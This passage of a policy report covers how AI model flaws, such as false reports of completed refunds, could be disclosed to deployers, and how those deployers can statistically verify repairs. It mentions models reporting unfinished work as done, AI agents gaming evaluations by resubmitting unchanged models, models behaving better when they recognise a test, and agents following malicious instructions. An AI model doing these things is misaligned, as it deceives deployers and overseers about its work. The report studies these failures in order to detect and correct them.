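A provider that ranks a flaw HIGH for clinics still has to tell the clinics. In nuclear regulation, the NRC sends such notices. It learns of defects from licensees and from suppliers' Part 21 reports, knows every licensee, can demand a sworn reply, and can order a repair. No single body can do all four for an AI model and the businesses that use it. The European Union's AI Office comes closest, but it deals mainly with providers, and its enforcement powers over them date only from 2 August 2026.

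### What the provider can do alone

The provider is usually best placed to learn of a flaw, since it holds the logs and receives the complaints. It can write to its own API customers and replace the model on its own servers. But it may lose customers if it issues a notice, and people who sue it may use the notice as evidence. In 2025, not every business that used the models could tell from OpenAI's posts about flattery or Anthropic's status page whether it was affected.

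A provider could also require replies by contract. Its terms might require any deployer with a medical product to name a safety contact and answer notices within ten days, or lose access. That would resemble the NRC's power over a licensee. But cutting off a clinic could do more harm than the flaw, and deployers could move to a rival with easier terms.

### The AI Office's powers over providers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises what EU law calls general-purpose AI models, which include foundation models. The law calls a company that builds such a model into its own product a "downstream provider", and whoever uses the finished system a "deployer". If a software firm builds a model into a tool for ordering medicines and sells the tool to clinics, the firm is the downstream provider and the clinics are deployers.

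Model providers must already keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on the model, so that those companies understand its capabilities and limitations, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the online text of the AI Act as amended up to 27 July 2026. A tendency to report unfinished tasks as done is arguably a limitation. But a provider could probably comply by updating a page on its website, because the article does not require it to send the new version to anyone. Models released under an open licence with public weights are exempt unless they pose systemic risks, and the users of open models are the hardest to trace.

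Models with "systemic risk" are, broadly, the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for this reporting.

| What happened | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
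| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

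These deadlines are much shorter than the 69 days or so that a nuclear supplier may take under Part 21, but the Code applies only once something serious has happened, whereas Part 21 covers a defect that *could* create a hazard. In the running example, the provider could know for months about 1,000 false reports a day without owing the AI Office an incident report, as long as it knew of no serious harm from them.

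The AI Office can act before an incident occurs. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand documents and other information by a set date, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This resembles the NRC's power to demand a sworn statement from a licensee. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do it, through an API or with the source code. It could not yet do this in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic vouched for their own repairs.

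*Article 93* allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Missing refunds would hardly qualify, though missed medicine orders might if enough clinics used the model.

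If the provider offers the AI Office commitments during their talks to address a systemic risk, the Commission may also close the case by making those commitments binding and declaring that it has no further grounds for action. A binding commitment is stronger than a public statement, but the article does not require anyone to test the repaired model before the case is closed. The NRC's old use of "resolved" had the same weakness.

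Articles 91 to 93 concern the Commission and the provider, and do not require anyone to warn the companies that use the model. Those companies can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that the model's provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. They must identify themselves and give reasons, and the Commission keeps the complaint confidential. A firm that sees one false confirmation every ten days would struggle to show that anyone had broken the law. Even if a hundred firms complained, none would learn of the others' complaints through this procedure.

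Derivative models are harder still to cover. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under Commission guidance of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only in some cases, with a suggested threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary further training uses far less, so for many derivatives no company has a model provider's duties for the changes.

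### The EU duty to warn deployers

The AI Act's closest equivalent to a nuclear notice covers finished systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Under Article 20, a company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also tell the authorities and investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem.

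Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they occurred. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. By comparison, the NRC may spend 18 months preparing a generic letter.

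Neither article is much use yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 73 depends on the same definition of high risk, so in practice it is delayed too.

Even then, the duty to warn covers only a company's own customers. Suppose a French firm's medical tool counts as high-risk and produces false reports because of a flaw in its AI model. The firm would warn its own clinics and the French authority. A Spanish firm using the same model might hear nothing unless the two countries' authorities compared reports and traced the fault to the model.

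### American agencies

The United States has no counterpart to the AI Office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models, in some cases under voluntary agreements with providers. In 2025 it found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI can also publish findings without the provider's help. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model weights anyone can download, worked like an NRC information notice. CAISI found that agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models tested.

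CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can order repairs, but only at federal civilian agencies. On 13 December 2020, after hackers had tampered with a network-management program called SolarWinds Orion, CISA told those agencies to disconnect the affected versions and to report by noon the next day that they had done so. Over these agencies, CISA has much the same powers as the NRC and can use them far faster. It could presumably issue a similar directive about a model that agencies use, provided the flaw threatened information security, which a false refund report probably would not. According to Longpre and colleagues, CISA's reporting form accepts only security incidents and has at least 18 compulsory fields.

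The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information-sharing centre, modelled on the centres that banks and power companies use to warn each other of cyberattacks. Such a centre could quickly send its members a notice but would have no authority to demand a reply.

### State offices and the attorneys general

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 is another of these state measures.

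These laws are about catastrophes. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The false refund reports would fall far below this threshold, and the flattery, the Claude faults and Grok's images probably would too. The Californian office can't order a repair either. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports, which would do little to help a deployer find out whether its own model is affected.

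State attorneys general have taken more interest in ordinary behavioural flaws. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Their letter mentioned several deaths, including the suicides of two teenagers. They wanted the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025).

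Several of those changes correspond to steps in the nuclear procedure. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists recall procedures "with provable track records of success", published timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs, and independent audits that regulators could review. MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* reports that the attorneys general also asked the companies to notify users exposed to such outputs. Companies already notify people this way after a data breach.

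Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force. They still carry some weight because the attorneys general who sign them can sue under state consumer law. The main gap is that the request covers notice to users and doesn't mention the businesses between them and the AI developer. Fox Rothschild warns that a business that only deploys a chatbot may also be liable for what the chatbot tells customers, so it would have good reason to want its own notice.

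### Nuclear operators' own organisation

Nuclear plants receive warnings from their own industry as well as from the NRC. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to it. INPO analyses events at plants and sends its members recommendations. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and check, among other things, what the plant has done about those recommendations. INPO cannot order a repair. Its influence comes partly from chief executives comparing their plants' ratings and partly from the industry's mutual insurer, which considers those ratings when it sets premiums. The NRC's power to close a plant that ignores other warnings adds to that influence.

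The nearest AI equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles INPO's exchange of experience, but the Forum has no equivalent of the plant visits or the insurer.

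INPO's members operate the plants, so a report to them reaches everyone who has to act, but the Forum's members make the models and do not include users such as clinics or restaurant chains. The Forum could help when several providers' models share a flaw, perhaps because of common training data. If the flaw is in only one provider's model, telling the other members does not help that provider's customers.

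### Why software disclosure fits AI badly

Software companies have handled shared faults for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a security hole tells the maker privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and then the details become public. A catalogue called CVE gives each hole a number, and a standard list of product names lets companies check quickly whether they use the affected software.

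*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explained why the CVE system works poorly for machine learning. CVE covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out most biased or misleading answers. A single wrong answer also proves little, because people expect a model to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is much less useful than a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter. The CVE catalogue had only two machine-learning entries at the time. When researchers discovered how to evade Cylance's malware detector, the CERT Coordination Center published a note about it, but the flaw never got a CVE number.

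Cattell and colleagues proposed a parallel system for flaws. The provider would first document the model's intent and scope, and any unexpected behaviour outside them would count as a flaw. An automated process would help reproduce reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes, much as an NRC review panel decides whether a proposed issue belongs in the programme. The provider could try to exclude an awkward use from the scope, so the proposal allows the scope to expand to common uses the provider didn't foresee. Organisers tested parts of this system, including the panel, at the DEF CON 32 security conference.

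### FLARE-AI's single form

Two years later, reporting was still fragmented. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and incident databases. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report, but there was little evidence that AI developers publish reports or pass them to competitors whose models might share the flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five different forms. The forms in the comparison range from 7 to 53 fields.

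Many of the forms omit facts that the recipient needs, such as the model's version and access route. Most also omit whether the flaw is already public, which recipients said was critical for deciding what to handle first. Only CERT's and Google's forms collect this. Few systems give guidance on reporting sexual images of children, where merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Someone reporting Grok's images of children could have faced this problem.

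FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, though a full report can have up to 30.

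The system then produces a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it. If the reporter has named a model, the suggestions include its developer. They can also include security agencies, coordinators such as CERT and public incident databases. The reporter either picks the recipients or downloads the file and sends it independently. CERT, MITRE (a non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue) and several AI developers helped with the design, and some of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their own systems.

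The evidence so far covers only whether people can use the form. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed the parts where the researchers got stuck. No one has yet measured the form's effect on the number of reports or the speed of repairs. Most of the people consulted came from North America and Europe.

FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which protects reporters and gives attackers no single archive to steal. But it also means the system cannot detect when 40 unrelated deployers report the same flaw, so a recipient would have to. Some security researchers worried that near-identical reports would flood the system and suggested software to detect duplicates. Because duplicate reports are the evidence that an issue is generic, the software would have to count them and keep their sources before merging them.

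FLARE-AI also sends information mainly to developers, agencies and databases, while a notice has to reach deployers. Its automatic routing depends on knowing which model is involved. A patient who reports a clinic's assistant may not know what model it uses, and if the model is a derivative, the company that made it may not be the one whose training caused the flaw. FLARE-AI does not yet handle such supply-chain flaws or format reports for regulators such as the AI Office.

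The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University uses a method similar to an NRC bulletin. It contacts the makers of products that a vulnerability may affect and generally publishes a note 45 days after first trying to reach them, whether or not a fix exists. The note lists each maker as affected, not affected or unknown. CERT can't force anyone to answer, but customers can see who hasn't. For an AI flaw, a similar list could show the status of the provider, the cloud resellers and the best-known derivatives, though a list of 10,000 deployers would be much harder to maintain.

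### The missing list of deployers

When the NRC sent its open-phase bulletin, it knew every plant concerned, because every power reactor needs a licence to operate. But anyone with a payment card can become a deployer of an AI model, and no public register shows who has built what on each model. The AI Act provides for an EU database, but only for high-risk systems. New York's law requires large developers to register, but not their customers.

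Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 deployments in the running example use the provider's API, 3,000 go through cloud resellers and 1,000 run downloaded weights. The provider can write to the operators of the first 6,000. The notice reaches 9,000 if the resellers forward it; otherwise, the operators of the remaining 40 per cent have to rely on the news. Even a correctly addressed notice may go unread, since the email on the account could belong to a contractor who left last year.

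For hosted models, a provider could put the notice in the API's replies. Web services can already attach a machine-readable warning that a service will soon shut down, and a similar field could carry the number of an open safety notice. The field would reach every product still in use, but developers would have to program their products to look for it.

Downloaded copies need a different approach, because nobody knows where they all are. The provider or a coordinator could keep a public list of flaws for deployers to check, as companies do with the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Every model would need a standard name, and Cattell and colleagues found that machine learning has no agreed equivalent of the software catalogue's product names. Deployers would also need to know which model they are running, and a firm that bought a renamed derivative may not know.

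A compulsory register of every restaurant with a chatbot would be expensive and soon out of date, and it would show attackers which model each restaurant uses. A register limited to uses such as ordering medicines would be far smaller and would still include most of the deployers for which a late notice is dangerous.

### How early to warn

A notice sent to thousands of deployers will also reach attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any central collection of unrepaired flaws. The usual practice in software security is to delay disclosure until the maker has had time to repair the flaw. The objection is that customers cannot protect themselves in the meantime, and that a maker under no public pressure may take longer. Longpre and colleagues cite research that found disclosure made companies patch flaws much faster.

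How long to wait depends on what the notice reveals. Suppose that, after a warning, deployers add checks that catch half of all false reports, reducing the number that get through from 1,000 a day to 500. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that attackers who know a triggering prompt would add 5,000 false reports a day, half of which the checks would catch. If the notice included the prompt, 3,000 a day would get through, three times as many as with no notice. If it left the prompt out, 500 would get through if attackers failed to work out the prompt and 3,000 if they succeeded, so issuing it would be better than no notice as long as their chance of success was below 20 per cent.

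A notice can be useful without explaining how to reproduce the failure. For example, a deployer can check with the refund system before confirming a refund to a customer, without having seen an example of the failure. The full details can go privately to the provider and a coordinator such as CERT. Withholding examples works less well later, when deployers need them to test the repair in their own products.

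The case for delaying a notice is stronger when the provider hosts the model, because it can repair the flaw for most users before publishing anything. But people who have downloaded the weights can't be warned privately, and some will never install a repair, so waiting leaves them uninformed without making the eventual announcement much safer.

Cattell and colleagues observe that outsiders often can't reproduce a fault in a hosted model once the provider has replaced the model. Unless an outsider recorded the failure beforehand, none can compare the model's behaviour before and after the repair. This is a reason to inform at least one outside body early, even when the public notice has to wait.

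### Powers of the possible issuers

| Issuer | Can it learn of the flaw? | Can it reach deployers? | Can it compel a reply? | Can it order a repair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC, for comparison | Yes | Every licensee | Yes | Yes, within the backfit rule |
| Provider | Usually first | Its own customers | Only by contract | It can repair the model it hosts, but not downloaded copies |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports, complaints, expert alerts and its own tests | No list of them | From providers | Yes, from providers; measures against a systemic risk need an evaluation first |
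| National authorities in the EU, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Incident reports | Mainly through the company that supplies the system | Yes | Yes, for the system |
| CAISI | Its own tests | Only by publishing | No | No |
| CISA | Reports of security incidents | Federal agencies directly, others by publishing | From federal civilian agencies | At federal civilian agencies |
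| AI information-sharing centre, as proposed | From members | Members | No | No |
| State offices in California and New York | Reports of the gravest incidents | No list of them | From large developers, on those incidents | No |
| State attorneys general | Complaints and investigations | Only by publishing | Through legal demands | Through the courts |
| CERT Coordination Center | Reports from researchers | By publishing; it contacts makers directly | No, but it shows who has not answered | No |
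| Frontier Model Forum | From members | No; its members are providers | Only as members agree | No |

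## Tests a deployer can use to confirm that a flaw is gone

Suppose that three weeks after the clinics receive their notice, the provider announces that it has repaired the flaw. Before letting the model order medicines again, each clinic needs to know whether the repaired version is answering its requests, whether that version makes fewer false reports, and whether the repair works in the clinic's own product without causing new faults. Most published experiments are about identifying the version.

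### Which version is answering

API customers have to trust that the text they receive comes from the model named in the response. In September 2025, some Claude customers may still have been using unrepaired servers after Anthropic had said that a misrouting problem was resolved.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a standard statistical comparison. The user sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects the answers. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two identical copies rarely give identical answers. The test therefore measures how alike the answers are:

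distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the API's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

The match between two answers to one prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. Suppose 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average within each group but at 9 between the groups. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the user shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the two sources probably differ.

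In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent. The differences came from watermarking (a hidden pattern in the text) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

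Llama's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can run a reference copy. A customer of a closed model has to use the same model from another provider as the reference, for example by comparing Claude on Amazon Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own API. If the two match, they probably run the same version, but it could be the old version that still has the flaw.

### Detecting the moment of change

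The other possible reference is the same API at an earlier date. After a repair, a deployer wants to see a difference from that reference, unless the deployer is still using an old snapshot.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to detect a change in a model. They send the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the API reports for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages over several. In laboratory trials it could detect a single step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

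They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so these detections remain unconfirmed. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new chips or software. This matters less here because the Claude faults were in the serving software, and a test of the weights alone would have missed them. A bigger limitation is that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, report these probabilities. The survey of providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic as not reporting them.

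The same group's next method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first words. With the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time. On these prompts it varies between the two, and a tiny change to the weights is enough to make it settle on one. A check needs only five such prompts with three answers each.

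Researchers found suitable prompts for 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. A deployer that had tested its product on the smaller model was now running it on a model it had never tested.

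### When some requests still reach the old version

Small checks work best when a change affects every request. Misrouting initially affected 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A test of fifteen requests would have had about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them, and a single odd answer would have been weak evidence of the flaw.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examines providers that secretly answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. A half-finished repair looks much the same to a customer. Detection is difficult because honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts. The researchers adjusted two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a cheaper model answering 10 per cent of them.

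Their own method runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest settings shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the replies that are still highly improbable. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 experimental settings, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time.

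In all three weaker results, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model. In one of them, the method had no power to detect the old release when it answered 10 per cent of requests, and only 7 per cent power when it answered 25 per cent. This weakness matters to a deployer checking a repair, because the deployer would be looking for the previous release. The method also requires the weights, so customers of closed models can't use it.

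When a product acts through other software, testers can compare the commands it sends as well as the text it writes. A refund assistant, for example, sends commands to a payment system. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their pattern of such commands. It reports detecting every substitution among 630 pairs of models, with false alarms in 7 per cent of cases where the provider had added its own system prompt.

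All these tests are weaker against a provider that intends to deceive. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. They also found that quantisation is hard to detect from a model's text. The classifiers they trained to tell quantised models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. For smaller models, the power of Model Equality Testing stayed below 20 per cent, far lower than Gao and colleagues had reported with similar prompts, so its power probably depends heavily on the model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, but providers would have to install it.

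Unofficial resellers are a particular risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three services that resell well-known models without disclosing where they get them. Eleven of the endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A clinic using such a service can't assume that a repair will reach it, and even a successful check covers only the period when it was run.

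### How many clean trials are enough

A deployer that knows it has the new version still doesn't know how often that version fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures are seen, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

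In the running example, the model made a false report on 1 in 10,000 requests. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is now lower than that, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. Even then, the deployments could still produce up to 100 false reports a day, because together they handle 10 million requests daily.

A deployer that runs 300 tests without a failure can only claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 1 per cent is a hundred times the rate before the repair. Even if the provider had changed nothing, the deployer would have had a 97 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests.

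Requiring zero failures also means rejecting some good repairs. A repair that cut the rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, would still produce at least one failure in 30,000 trials about a quarter of the time. Testers can reject fewer good repairs by running more trials and allowing a failure or two.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
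| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. Otherwise, they can respond to a failure by moving down the table until the model passes.

### Pooling tests across deployers

Few restaurants will run 30,000 tests, but 1,000 deployers running 300 each would have 300,000 in total, enough for the stricter bound. The requests can be cheap. API-TAIL collected 143,955 replies for about $30, although these came from fairly small models. Building a copy of the refund system for the tests, so that someone can check whether the refund actually went out, will probably cost more.

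The results can be added together only if all the deployers use the same version, through routes that run the same serving software. If 100 of the 1,000 deployers are still on the old version, their 30,000 trials are evidence about the wrong model.

The trials must also be independent. If every deployer downloads the same 300 prompts from the provider, the pool contains only 300 different cases, each repeated a thousand times. Even separately written tests may resemble one another within a deployer, because they use the same instructions and payment system. A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per deployer and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 300 and r = 0.01, the divisor is about 4, so the 300,000 trials count as about 75,000 independent trials, and the bound weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 25,000.

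The tests must also represent the uses that people care about. If only ten of the 1,000 deployers are clinics, the pool contains 3,000 medicine orders, and the bound for clinics is 1 in 1,000. A clinic that used the overall figure would be relying largely on tests from restaurants. As with the NRC's inspections of a sample of plants, a clean overall result can hide a problem confined to a few sites.

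Selective reporting could also bias the pooled results, because a deployer that finds a failure may not report it for fear of liability. Deployers should therefore sign up before testing, and the organiser should publish how many of them never sent results.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to find even with a large pool. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a billion by direct testing would take 3 billion clean trials.

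One alternative is importance sampling, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies to language models. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model fails once in ten attempts, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original. Each failure then counts as one thousandth of a failure, so the estimate for the original is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A few hundred samples can give an estimate that would otherwise require many thousands. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces the kinds of failure that are most likely in the original.

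In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift their effort to the partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. They judge this from the model's internal activity, which customers of an API can't see.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests. It uses the most failure-prone prompts among 1,000 to predict how failure-prone the worst prompt among 100,000 would be. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts.

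These methods suit a provider or an outside laboratory with access to the weights better than a clinic. They also require a clear way to recognise a failure. For example, the message "refund sent" is a failure only if the refund was not sent, and a tester can't tell that from the text alone.

### Whether repairs carry over to new cases

A model can pass every test in the original report and still fail when a customer words the request differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested repairs for this weakness. They worked partly at Anthropic and used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to make the repairs.

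Five agents worked on each of ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They proposed training methods, applied each for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores from three to five sets of tests whose questions they never saw. The researchers then tried the best methods on a further test that the agents didn't know about, in conversations where another AI invented fresh scenarios, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

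The agents' top-ranked method did better than the original model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and in the invented conversations in almost every case. But when the agents tuned a repair to a single set of tests, the improvement did not generalise. A provider that trains a model until it handles the refund requests in a bug report may therefore have fixed little more than those requests.

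The improvements were also partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system of agents closed 23 or 29 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The safety tests averaged about 200 examples each, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 1.5 per cent.

The agents' best methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

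In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The repaired model scored 65 per cent on the researchers' audit, compared with 72 per cent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If repairs become this quick, testing them may take longer than making them.

### New faults caused by the repair

Chen and colleagues also found that all ten repairs reduced the ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. In a refund assistant, that decline would be a new fault, even if the repair had removed the original one.

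The study's own check on general ability missed these declines. With 200 questions, it would reliably reject only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but can't show that nothing changed. Testers would need roughly 6,000 questions for each version to detect a 2-point drop from a score of 80 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions. A provider's report of "no significant regression" therefore means little unless the provider also states how large a regression its test could have detected.

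A repair can change behavior unrelated to the flaw. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, their test detected a change in how it continued paragraphs from Wikipedia. So a clinic has reason to rerun its whole regression test after a repair to refund messages, even if its product never sends refunds.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 submitted methods as cheating. In most of those cases, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A provider under pressure could do the same. An unrepaired model has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 30,000-trial test, so a provider that ran the test 20 times and published only the best result would have a 64 per cent chance of a false pass.

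### Repairs and flaws in derivative models

A derivative model can keep a flaw that the provider has removed from the original, and it can also lose a safeguard. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Chauvin and colleagues, found that further training can make a model less safe even when the trainers don't intend it. A deployer that trains the repaired model on its own customer conversations could undo the repair in the same way. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

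Flaws may also pass between models through data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes acquired the obsession, even though the numbers never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues saw this in several OpenAI models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and another team saw it in one of Google's Gemma models.

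The 2026 paper disputes the cause and attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the weights. If so, the risk depends on the derivative's training method. Either way, a developer can't rule out an inherited flaw by searching the training data for examples of it. A love of cats is very different from false reports of completed work, and the two may not spread equally easily. The practical answer is to test the derivative itself.

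### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any repair that made the model more likely to notice an evaluation. This keeps a repair from making the problem worse, but the model may have been able to recognise tests before the repair.

Test requests are often easy to spot because they contain details such as a customer called "Test User" or an order numbered 12345. Deployers can make them less obvious by adapting real requests after removing personal details. For some flaws, they can also count failures in live use. For example, a shop can compare every message that reports a refund with the payment system's records. If each deployment handles 1,000 requests a day, one deployer would collect 30,000 trials in 30 days, and all 10,000 deployments together would collect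 300,000 in about 43 minutes.

Like the date change in 2000, this method tests the repair in real use. It also puts customers at risk, unless the product checks the payment records before it shows the message. The method doesn't work for flattery, because there is no record of how much praise a user's business plan deserved.

### The smallest evidence package

Verified closure requires more than one test, but the list of necessary evidence can be short. For the false refund and medicine reports, the minimum would be as follows.

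| Evidence | Who supplies it | Minimum in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test can find the flaw | The provider, with an outside body present | The old version fails the test at about the known rate |
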